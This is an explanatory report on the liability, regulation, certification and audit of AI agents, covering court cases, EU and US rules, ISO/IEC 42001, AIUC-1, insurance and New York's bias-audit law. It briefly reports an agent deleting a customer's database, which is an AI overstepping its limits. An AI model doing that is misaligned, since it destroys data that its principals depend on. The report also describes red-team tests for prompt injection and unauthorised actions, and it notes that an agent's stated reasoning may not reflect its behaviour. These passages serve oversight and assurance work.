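A customer who loses money because of an agent will usually seek compensation first from the company that deployed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case from February 2024, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket after his grandmother's death and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

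Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate, and that Moffatt did not have to check the chatbot's answer against another page of the same site. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

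The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case also concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that took action. But a company would seem to have no better defence if its system had issued the wrong ticket itself. The tribunal also asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, which gives deployers a practical reason to test their agents.

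*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the vendor's liability. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and says its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and argued that the employers, not Workday, made the decisions.

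In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the main claims to proceed. It reasoned that employers may have delegated the traditional job of rejecting candidates to Workday, which would make the company their legal agent, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf. This legal meaning applies whether or not the software is an AI agent. In May 2025 the court let the age claim go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

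If the court's reasoning holds, vendors and deployers could both be liable for the same rejection. Vendors would then have a stronger reason to share their test results with deployers, although they might instead use contracts to shift the cost of liability to deployers.

The EU is also making it easier to claim compensation from software makers. A new product liability directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damage to property or the loss of personal files without proving negligence, though they must still show a defect and the harm it caused. The directive would not help a company in PocketOS's position, because only individuals can claim and it excludes data used for professional purposes.

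### US state laws

Several American states have gone further than the federal government on automated decisions. California's privacy regulations, approved in September 2025, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about jobs, housing, education, healthcare or lending. A business must tell people before it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and in many cases let them opt out. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

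California is unusually specific about how a human must be involved for a decision to fall outside these rules. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the one European data-protection authorities use. It is easier to apply than the UK's "meaningful human involvement" because a deployer can check each of the three conditions.

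Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep records from automated hiring systems for four years. The EU's AI Act will require employers to keep logs for only six months. A rejected applicant may take longer than that to suspect discrimination, so an employer that deletes its logs after six months might have no records to defend itself with.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants. Employers must also give notice when they use AI for employment decisions. The prohibition is based on an agent's effect, so an employer could violate it without intending to discriminate.

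### Which principles have a legal counterpart?

The voluntary principles and the law overlap most where an agent makes decisions about people. The table lists the closest legal duty for each principle. The AI Act duties in the table apply only to high-risk systems unless stated otherwise, and will not start before December 2027.

| Principle | Closest legal duty | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
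| Bounded authority | Follow the provider's instructions (AI Act). Use no more personal data than necessary (GDPR). | Spending limits, and most permissions that don't involve personal data |
| Named owner | Assign people to oversee the system (AI Act). Make a senior manager responsible for model risk (some UK banks). | An owner for most other agents |
| Human oversight | Give overseers competence, training and authority (AI Act). Provide human intervention for many automated decisions (GDPR). | How many errors reviewers must catch |
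| Traceability | Keep logs for at least six months (AI Act). | Logs that only the vendor controls |
| Testing | The provider must make the system accurate and robust (AI Act). | The deployer's own tests in its own workplace |
| Monitoring | Watch the system and report serious incidents (AI Act). | How quickly the deployer must notice a decline |
| Ability to stop the agent | Suspend a system that presents a risk (AI Act). | Stop drills and response times |
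| Checks on the agent's information | Use relevant and representative data (AI Act). | Memory and documents in low-risk work |
| Fairness across a workflow | Do not discriminate (equality and employment law). | Small biases at each step that nobody measures |
| Telling people about the agent | Tell people they are dealing with AI (AI Act, already in force for providers). | Staff training beyond a general duty to support it |
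| Cost limits | None | Everything |
| Keeping staff skills | None | Everything |

The AI Act and the voluntary frameworks differ in emphasis most clearly on testing. The Act assigns most of the technical work to the provider, while the frameworks recommend that the deployer also test the agent in its own setting. The provider may have tested the agent with different documents, tools and instructions, so a deployer could meet its duties under Article 26 and still know little about how often the agent fails in that setting.

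Most of the right-hand column describes the purchasing agent's whole legal position. The agent makes no decisions about individuals, so the high-risk rules and the limits on automated decisions do not apply to it. If it orders 300 chairs instead of 30, the contract may well bind the company, and setting a limit on quantities is up to the company.

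## What do standards and certificates prove?

A certificate is a third party's statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. Where the law leaves an agent's safeguards to the company that runs it, a customer or board may ask for a certificate if they want more than the company's word. The certificate's value depends on what the certifier examined. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, certifiers examine how a company manages its AI. Under AIUC-1, a newer private standard, they examine a particular agent. Companies also cite NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but nobody certifies them against it.

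### ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, meaning that it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how a particular product performs. To meet it, a company must:

1. Decide which parts of its business and which uses of AI the management system covers.
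2. Adopt an AI policy and make people responsible for carrying it out.
3. Assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society.
4. Choose controls to deal with those risks. The standard lists 38, and the company must justify leaving any out.
5. Monitor the results, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review them.
6. Correct failures and deal with their causes.

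The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose it decides that up to 5% of its purchasing agent's orders may be wrong, records that decision, and monitors the rate. It could satisfy the standard with an agent that gets 100 of its 2,000 monthly orders wrong. Another company could have a nearly faultless agent and fail to meet the standard because the company never assessed the risks.

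A certification audit has two stages. The auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready. They then interview staff and examine records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. The company must deal with any serious failure before it gets the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

Auditors work from samples. If a company has 80 AI systems and the auditors pick ten at random, there is a seven in eight chance that they never look at the purchasing agent. If they do pick it, they will probably ask for its risk assessment, test results and record of faults, but they do not have to run 600 test orders of their own.

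ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds to the general rules for certifying management systems, which already prohibit certifiers from offering consultancy on those systems. Auditors must know enough about AI to judge the systems they audit, and the certifier must allow enough time for the audit. A national accreditation body can check that a certifier meets these requirements. A buyer should look for that accreditation, because a certificate from an unaccredited firm may be based on much less work.

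Better auditors still audit a company's management system, not its products. Under the general certification rules, a company may not put its certification mark on a product, since customers might think the certifier had approved the product. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is reasonable evidence that a company has a working process for finding and fixing problems with AI, but it does not show that certified companies have fewer problems.

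### NIST's framework and its agent initiative

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company using an AI purchasing agent would set policies and name an owner (govern), work out what the agent is for and who could lose money (map), estimate its error rate (measure), and decide whether to cap its orders or stop using it (manage).

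The framework has no direct route to certification, as security specialist Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. A vendor that claims to follow it is therefore describing its own work. A buyer can learn more by asking for what the vendor produced under "measure", such as the agent's error rate and how the vendor estimated it.

NIST has also begun work specifically on agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to Rushali's *NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative (CAISI)* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the initiative's three parts: support for industry-led standards, support for open-source protocols that agents can share, and research on agents' security and identity.

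The first steps were consultations. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists a request for information on securing agents, listening sessions on barriers to adoption, and the paper on agent identity, all with deadlines in March or early April. The consultations collected opinions and set no requirements that an auditor could check. The work on agent identity is unfinished. Pillsbury advises financial institutions to take part early because the eventual standards may influence what customers and supervisors demand.

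### How AIUC-1 certifies an agent

AIUC-1 comes closer to answering the question a buyer usually has, because certification includes tests of the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup that owns the standard, explains the process in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. An outside auditor accredited by AIUC examines the controls that apply to the agent. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate.

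The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas. The examples below show the kind of measure each area covers.

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Prevent the agent from leaking personal data |
| Security | Resist prompt injection, which means instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads |
| Safety | Prevent harmful output |
| Reliability | Block tool calls that the agent has no authority to make |
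| Accountability | Keep logs, and tell users that they are dealing with AI |
| Society | Guard against use of the agent in cyberattacks |

AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns once a year. The American firm Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and the British standards company BSI also offers the certification. A company that already governs its AI may be able to get a certificate in five to ten weeks, according to the consultancy CompliancePoint in *What is AIUC-1*.

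AIUC's submission shows how the parts fit together, using the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The auditor looks for settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, limits on the size or frequency of transactions, and records of each tool call. Human approval of sensitive actions is an optional supplementary control. A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its role.

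The same tests on the purchasing agent would probably reveal a missing £10,000 limit. They might miss the split orders unless a tester thought to ask for £48,000 of equipment, and they would be unlikely to catch the order for 300 chairs.

Zeltser has several doubts about the process. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. The vendor also chooses its auditor, so auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be quick and lenient. Documents alone can satisfy some safety and society controls. AIUC also accredits the auditors for its own standard, whereas national bodies accredit the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001.

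### KPMG's certificate for aIQ Capture

KPMG (2026), the American audit and advisory firm, announced on 27 August that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to get an AIUC-1 certificate. The certificate covers aIQ Capture, an agent KPMG built for its own use. According to CFO Dive, the agent interviews KPMG's professionals by voice and turns what they know into material that colleagues can use in client work. KPMG has also had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management of AI since November 2025.

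The agent went through more than 900 technical tests covering invented answers, conversations about high-risk subjects, harmful content, prompt injection and other scenarios meant to strain it. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal who oversees responsible AI, told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

That is a good result, but the tests may have found minor faults, so the agent did not necessarily pass all 900. KPMG's announcement does not give the pass mark, the results by category, or the version of the agent or its underlying model. How serious a fault is also depends on the agent's work. If aIQ Capture attributed the wrong view to a tax specialist, a security tester might call the error minor, but a team that relied on it could give a client bad advice.

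Because the testers were trying to provoke failures, even 900 clean tests would not give a failure rate for everyday interviews. They would support a rate below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, if they were independent and typical of the agent's work.

The tests also don't put a firm limit on the risk of attack. If a fifth of them, or 180, were prompt injections and all of those attacks failed, that would support a success rate below about 1.7% for similar attacks. But an attacker can keep trying new kinds and reuse any that work.

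| What a buyer might conclude | Does the certificate support it? |
|---|---|
| Someone outside KPMG tried to make aIQ Capture fail. | Yes |
| The tests found no serious vulnerability. | Yes, according to KPMG |
| The agent reports experts' views accurately. | Partly, if the tests for invented answers resembled real interviews |
| The agent in use today is the one AIUC tested. | Only if the version, model and settings match |
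| KPMG's other agents are secure. | No |
| KPMG gives good advice about agents. | No |

Tahirkheli similarly said that certification is "evidence of rigor" but does not eliminate risk. She also said that some agents do not need independent certification, and that the amount of testing should depend on an agent's purpose, authority, access and potential impact. By that measure, a purchasing agent that can commit £500,000 a day may need more testing than aIQ Capture.

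### After the certificate

Suppose AIUC tests an agent on 1 September and the vendor replaces its model on 15 September. If the next quarterly tests are on 1 December, customers could use an untested combination of agent and model for 11 weeks while the certificate remains valid. Quarterly testing is still much better than an annual audit alone, which could leave such a change untested for almost a year.

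AIUC recommends in its submission a reassessment after any material change. Its examples include new models and tools, a higher approval threshold, a different group of customers and a serious near miss. The company would normally repeat only the tests that the change affects. A buyer could write these examples into its contract and ask the vendor for new results each time.

The deployer can also change the risk without touching the agent. KPMG names Cursor among the companies with AIUC-1 certificates, and Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's database in April. KPMG's announcement does not give the date of Cursor's certificate, so Cursor may have been certified after the deletion. Either way, an audit of Cursor's product would not have covered the key in PocketOS's files or the cloud provider's lack of a confirmation step.

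AIUC acknowledged to the Financial Stability Board that a vendor's certificates do not by themselves show that a bank has set up and controlled an agent properly. It wants banks to assess each important deployment separately, with the tools, permissions and human approvals used in that deployment, and to remain responsible for the result.

AIUC acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in these recommendations. It suggests outside review where an agent has substantial autonomy or a bank lacks independent experts, which would create demand for the service it sells. Its admissions about what certificates cannot show are more persuasive, because they could reduce its sales. It also warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence". If 50 banks bought agents that had passed the same tests, all of those agents could share a weakness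 that the tests missed.

Zeltser suggests that buyers find out which agent, model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered, and ask for the latest quarterly results. They should also check whether the vendor has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the vendor can't identify the version that was tested, the buyer has very little evidence about the version being bought.

### European harmonised standards

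KPMG says in its announcement that AIUC-1 puts the EU's AI Act and several other frameworks into practice. Under the Act, however, only European harmonised standards have a special legal effect. The European Commission asks standards bodies to write them, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this means the authorities must assume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise.

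The European Commission has requested standards in ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The Commission considers that standard's goals and definitions too different from those of the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard.

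The European bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the new standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published it, according to Digital Policy Alert. In May they had also invited comments on drafts of *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* on logging.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
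| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft went out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027 |

The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit start on 2 December 2027. If the logging standard comes out on schedule and takes three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal, as EN 18286 did, vendors will have only about three months to use it before the rules apply.

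The quality management standard EN 18286 gives vendors a clearer way to meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the standard "changes everything", but like ISO/IEC 42001, it deals with an organisation's processes. A vendor could follow it and get no presumption that its hiring agent is accurate or that people can oversee the agent properly, because other standards cover those requirements.

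A provider can also gain the presumption without an outside check. For most Annex III uses, including hiring and credit, the Act lets providers assess their own systems. An employer that buys a hiring agent should therefore ask whether anyone independent confirmed that the vendor follows the standard. The employer still has its own duties, such as assigning competent reviewers, whatever standard the vendor follows.

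Because these standards carry so much legal weight, it matters who writes them. A non-governmental organisation complained that private bodies were designing them without enough transparency or public involvement. The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of the standards meaningful. The Ombudsman still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

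### Will insurers discipline deployers?

Insurers pay when an agent they cover fails, while standards bodies and certifiers usually don't, so some people expect insurers to demand better controls. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist made this argument to Fortune (2025), pointing to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, UL's electrical safety tests and the crash tests that car insurers developed. In each case, insurers had a financial reason to find out what caused losses and to reward customers who prevented them.

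An insurer could do the same for agents. If it charged £20,000 a year less to companies that put a daily cap on their purchasing agents, many would add one, even if their managers doubted they needed it. The insurer could also refuse to cover an agent that can change suppliers' bank details. Voluntary frameworks can't put this kind of pressure on companies.

To set such prices, the insurer needs to know how often agents cause losses, but it has little experience to go on. If it covers 100 companies and each has a 1% chance of a serious claim in a year, there is a 37% chance that it will see no claims. If each company's risk is 2%, that chance is still 13%. The insurer could therefore learn little from a first year without claims about whether its prices were right or its required controls worked. Fire and car insurers learned from a very large number of claims over decades, but agents change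 every few months.

Insurers can also protect themselves by covering less. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that excludes losses from agents has no financial reason to prevent those losses. Even without such an exclusion, a cyber policy might not pay for the 300 chairs, because nobody attacked the company and the agent acted within its permissions.

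Even when insurance covers a loss, it pays only up to a limit. If an attacker used the purchasing agent to steal £960,000 and the policy limit was £500,000, the company would bear the other £460,000. Some harm may never lead to a claim. An applicant who does not know that a hiring agent discriminated against them is unlikely to sue, so the insurer pays nothing and has little reason to look for the problem.

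AIUC has an additional conflict of interest. It writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that if AIUC certified agents too leniently, it would lose money when those agents failed.

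The strength of that reply depends on who bears the losses. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, describes insurance through the Lloyd's of London market as giving the tester "skin in the game". But if the underwriters carry most of the risk and AIUC mainly earns fees, AIUC could profit from certifying more agents even if claims rose. The underwriters might eventually withdraw, but probably only after several bad years.

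The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, buys most of the cars it crash-tests and publishes bad results as well as good ones. But vendors apply for AIUC-1 certificates voluntarily, and a vendor that fails has no obvious reason to announce it. AIUC could make its case easier to judge by publishing how many agents fail its tests, how much of each insured loss it bears itself, and how often certified agents lead to claims.

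## What can an independent auditor conclude about an agent?

A certificate covers a vendor's product or a company's management system, so a company may still want someone to examine its agent in its own systems. It can hire an accountant for a formal assurance engagement, and the accountant can conclude that the agent kept to particular limits over a particular period. A conclusion that the agent is safe or trustworthy is much harder to justify, because there are no generally accepted criteria for either.

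### An engagement on a purchasing agent

Suppose a company wants an accountant to examine the purchasing agent described earlier, which raises 2,000 orders a month. Under the international standard ISAE 3000, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The accountant confirms that their firm is independent and that enough evidence exists. If the vendor will not release any logs, the accountant may have to turn the job down.
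2. The company and the accountant agree on the subject, which is the limits on the agent's orders from January to June.
3. They settle the criteria. One might be that no order above £10,000 goes out without a named manager's approval. Another might be that orders to one supplier need approval once they exceed £25,000 in 30 days.
4. The accountant decides how serious a breach would have to be to matter to the report's readers.
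5. The accountant gathers evidence and writes the conclusion.

The agent raised 12,000 orders in those six months. Both criteria are numerical, so a computer can compare every order with the approvals, and the accountant does not need to sample. The accountant would also try to get oversized and split orders through.

Other criteria require a sample. If the company also wants to know how often the agent bought the wrong thing, someone has to look at individual orders. A sample of 60 with no errors supports an error rate below about 5%, which could still mean 600 wrong orders. A sample of 600 with no errors supports a rate below about 0.5%. But if the vendor replaced the model on 1 April, the accountant has two versions to test, and splitting the 600 orders equally between them would support only a rate below about 1% for each.

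The accountant then has four possible conclusions.

| What the accountant finds | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| Every order met the criteria, or the few exceptions were trivial. | Unmodified: the company complied in all material respects. |
| Someone switched off the 30-day limit for a week in May. | Qualified: the company complied except in that week. |
| Staff regularly raised the limits to let orders through. | Adverse: the company did not comply. |
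| The records for most of the period are missing. | Disclaimer: the accountant cannot reach a conclusion. |

The number of exceptions matters less than their size and cause. Ten orders that went £20 over the limit because of delivery charges are probably trivial, but a single unapproved order for £48,000 may not be.

American accountants would use the attestation standards of their professional institute, the AICPA. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes common rules that apply to every engagement and further rules that depend on the level of service. An examination gives reasonable assurance, and a review gives limited assurance. In the third type, agreed-upon procedures, the accountant runs tests the client has specified and reports the results without a conclusion.

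Agreed-upon procedures may suit agents quite well. A report might state that the accountant submitted 50 orders above £10,000 and the system refused all 50. Readers learn what happened, but they have to judge for themselves whether 50 orders were enough and whether those were the right tests.

### Why the criteria are the hard part

An accountant can test whether an agent kept to a spending limit because anyone who examines the same records should reach the same answer. Companies often want broader conclusions about the agent.

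| What the company wants to claim | What the accountant would need first |
|---|---|
| The agent stays within its authority. | A list of its limits, and of who may approve exceptions |
| The agent buys the right things. | A definition of a wrong order, and the highest acceptable error rate |
| The agent treats suppliers fairly. | A list of acceptable reasons to prefer one supplier, and a way to detect other reasons |
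| The agent is trustworthy. | Several narrower claims to replace this one |

ISAE 3000 lets accountants presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law or from a recognised body of experts that consulted openly. There are no generally adopted criteria of this kind for assessing agents, so a company will usually have to write its own, and the accountant must judge whether they are suitable.

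This gives the accountant some power to challenge weak limits. If the company set its approval threshold at £5 million, the accountant could refuse the engagement because a clean report would mislead its readers. The accountant could also object that a limit on single orders is incomplete without a cumulative one. But accountants may know little about purchasing or AI, and a company that dislikes the objection can approach another firm.

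Accounting firms have been cautious about broad conclusions. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) quotes Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK technology risk leader, who said the Big Four were "still quite a way away" from unequivocal assurance over an AI model because models change over time and do not always react the same way. The firms could also face large liabilities if a product they had assured did not work.

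The firms have since expanded their services. In September 2025, KPMG announced services that include monitoring agents' behaviour (Bramwell, 2025). In August 2026, Deloitte announced a package that includes risk assessments, model validation and assurance reports (Deloitte, 2026). Deloitte's announcement gives no example of an opinion on an agent, so it does not show that the firms have solved the problem Morgan described.

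### What the accounting bodies did in 2026

The professional bodies have mostly worked on other subjects this year. In February the IAASB (2026), which wrote ISAE 3000, published feedback from roundtables on technology in auditing. Participants discussed how audit firms use AI in their own work, for example to detect anomalies, rather than how to audit a client's agent. They expected agents to coordinate more of the firms' audit work in future.

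Also in February, a board of the AICPA (2026) voted to seek comments on changes to the American attestation standards, partly to deal with emerging areas. WICPA's *AICPA proposes updates to attestation standards* (2026) mentions sustainability, digital assets, cybersecurity and governance as areas of growing demand, but not AI. The proposal would add two subject-specific sections, both for sustainability reports, according to RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards*. The board is also considering guidance on agentic AI, but Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* describes it as guidance for auditors who use the technology.

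New requirements on using outside experts apply to ISAE 3000 engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to RSM's *IAASB issues new amendments on using the work of external experts*. The requirements are not about AI, but they will affect engagements on agents because an accountant who examines an agent will often need a specialist to attack it or inspect its permissions. Under the related ethics rules, the accountant must consider whether that specialist is competent and objective, so someone who helped the vendor build the agent would be a poor choice.

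None of this gives accountants criteria for examining agents. The AICPA and its Canadian counterpart have urged accountants to help shape such criteria, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. Until someone sets them, two firms could examine similar agents against very different criteria and both issue clean reports.

### Deloitte's case for continuous assurance

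Deloitte wants assurance to be continuous because agents can make thousands of decisions a day. At that pace, documents soon go out of date, a test on a single day provides limited confidence, and interviews with staff are less useful as evidence. The main evidence would be telemetry, including prompts, tool calls, escalations and human interventions.

Deloitte also expects auditors to examine individual agents less. Large companies may soon have tens of thousands of uses for agents, too many to test by hand, so Deloitte expects them to automate the testing. Auditors would then check the governance framework around the agents instead of repeating technical tests that the automated controls had already run. For example, they would check whether the company has a full inventory of its agents, classifies them by risk, monitors the right things and keeps people responsible for important decisions.

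The argument for telemetry is fairly strong. With good records, an accountant can check all 12,000 orders against a spending limit, and can see in April, rather than July, that the model has changed. Deloitte goes too far when it claims that telemetry also shows why an agent acted, because an agent's written reasoning may not explain its behaviour.

The shift to assuring the framework is riskier, because a sound framework can still let an unfit agent through. Suppose a company proposes 1,000 agents, 50 of them are unfit for their work, and its reviews catch 90% of those. An auditor might reasonably call the framework effective, but five unfit agents would go live, and the purchasing agent could be one of them. If the auditor also picked 30 of the 955 live agents at random and tested them perfectly, the auditor would still have about an 85% chance of missing all five.

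Auditors can reduce this risk by testing the framework as well as reading about it. For example, an auditor could secretly submit an agent with a known fault and see whether the company's reviews and automated tests reject it. The auditor should also repeat some of the automated tests, because a test with a lenient AI grader may pass agents that a person would fail. Auditors should separately examine an agent that can commit £500,000 a day. Deloitte accepts that organisations with high-risk or complex uses will still need direct technical testing.

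The auditor also depends on telemetry that the client controls. The client decides what the system records, how long to keep the records and what to show the auditor. Tamper-evident logs solve only part of this problem, because they can't reveal an event that the system never recorded.

Deloitte says auditors should check whether telemetry is complete, but does not explain how. An auditor can find orders missing from the log by checking suppliers' invoices, but blocked orders and reads of confidential files produce no invoices. To test whether the log captures these events, the auditor could make 100 such requests at unannounced times and look for them in the log. If all 100 are there, the system probably records at least 97% of similar requests.

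Continuous assurance could also compromise the auditor's independence. If an auditor's software checks the agent every day and managers rely on its alerts to stop bad orders, the software becomes one of the company's controls. The auditor would then have to judge how well their own software works.

### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to get an independent bias audit every year for software that substantially helps them decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The law applies to many kinds of scoring software and could cover an agent that ranks candidates.

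The law avoids much of the difficulty with criteria by specifying what the auditor must calculate. The main figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit under it would not have tested the age and disability claims in Derek Mobley's case against Workday.

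#### Few employers published an audit

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search by 155 students, who spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers in late 2023 looking for audits and notices to candidates. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both in a form that met the researchers' understanding of the law. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

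These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, so two employers could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

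The researchers call this situation "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is hiding a bad result. A central public register of audits might help, but the city doesn't keep one.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers did publish were below 0.8. That is suspiciously few, because people who work in the audit industry said in a related set of interviews that many of these tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer might well prefer not to publish, since fines under the law reach at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

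Gerchick and colleagues (2025) also had extensive difficulty locating the audits and extracting their data. They found 116 public audits from the law's first 16 months.

#### The city rarely checked

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which came out in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

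Candidates also had trouble complaining. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer allegedly breaking the law. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

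The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly. It promised better reviews of the audits and said it would consult the city's technology experts, which it had rarely done. But it declined to look into why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about. It blamed limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread violations. Its own reviews had missed so much that they were unlikely to produce such evidence.

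Enforcement may become stricter. The department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new division for research and analytics, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's priorities and advises employers to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

New York's experience suggests that legally requiring audits is not enough. The city could have learned more by collecting all the audits itself and making every large employer declare whether and how it uses such a tool. It could then at least have investigated employers whose declarations looked implausible. The law did produce some public data and a market for auditors, and one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. But *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether the law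 has reduced discrimination.

### Can a firm audit what it advised on?

Some of the 17 potential problems in New York concerned the independence of the auditors. The same question arises for the large accounting firms, which both advise companies on AI and sell assurance over it. In its August announcement, Deloitte offers both services together as "end-to-end support". Kissin compares the firms' interest in AI with the money they made from checking companies' environmental and social reports.

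The danger is self-review, where people judge their own earlier work. Suppose a firm's consultants advise the purchasing agent's deployer to set the 30-day limit at £25,000. If the firm's auditors later assess whether the limits are suitable, they have a reason not to fault their colleagues' advice.

Several rules already deal with this:

- The international ethics code for accountants prohibits a firm from taking management decisions about the thing it is assuring. If the firm has done other work that creates a self-review threat, it must reduce the threat to an acceptable level, for example by using a separate team, or give up one of the jobs.
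- The code is stricter for a firm that audits the accounts of a listed company. The firm may not provide any service to that company that might lead it to review its own work in the audit.
- The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally prohibits the auditor of a listed company from designing its financial information systems or running its internal audit. An agent that feeds payments into the accounts could well count as part of such a system.
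- The internal auditors' standards presume that auditors have lost their objectivity if they ran an activity within the previous 12 months.

The AICPA has also clarified its independence requirements for attestation engagements, effective 15 June 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement*.

These rules apply to accountants and internal auditors, but a technology consultancy can sell what it calls an AI audit without following any of them. Kissin reports that AI developers themselves supply most AI assurance in the UK, and that some of it is little more than light advice.

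The rules also apply to one client at a time. A firm could design governance frameworks for half the companies in an industry and assure the frameworks of the other half. It would never review its own work, but its auditors might hesitate to criticise a design that its consultants sell to other companies. This is a particular concern if auditors start to assess frameworks more than agents, as Deloitte recommends.

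Independence does not guarantee careful work. Journal of Accountancy reports warnings from accountants about "fast and easy" SOC reports, which cover the controls at service providers. An independent firm that competes on speed may test too little to find problems.

### The UK's plan for better auditors

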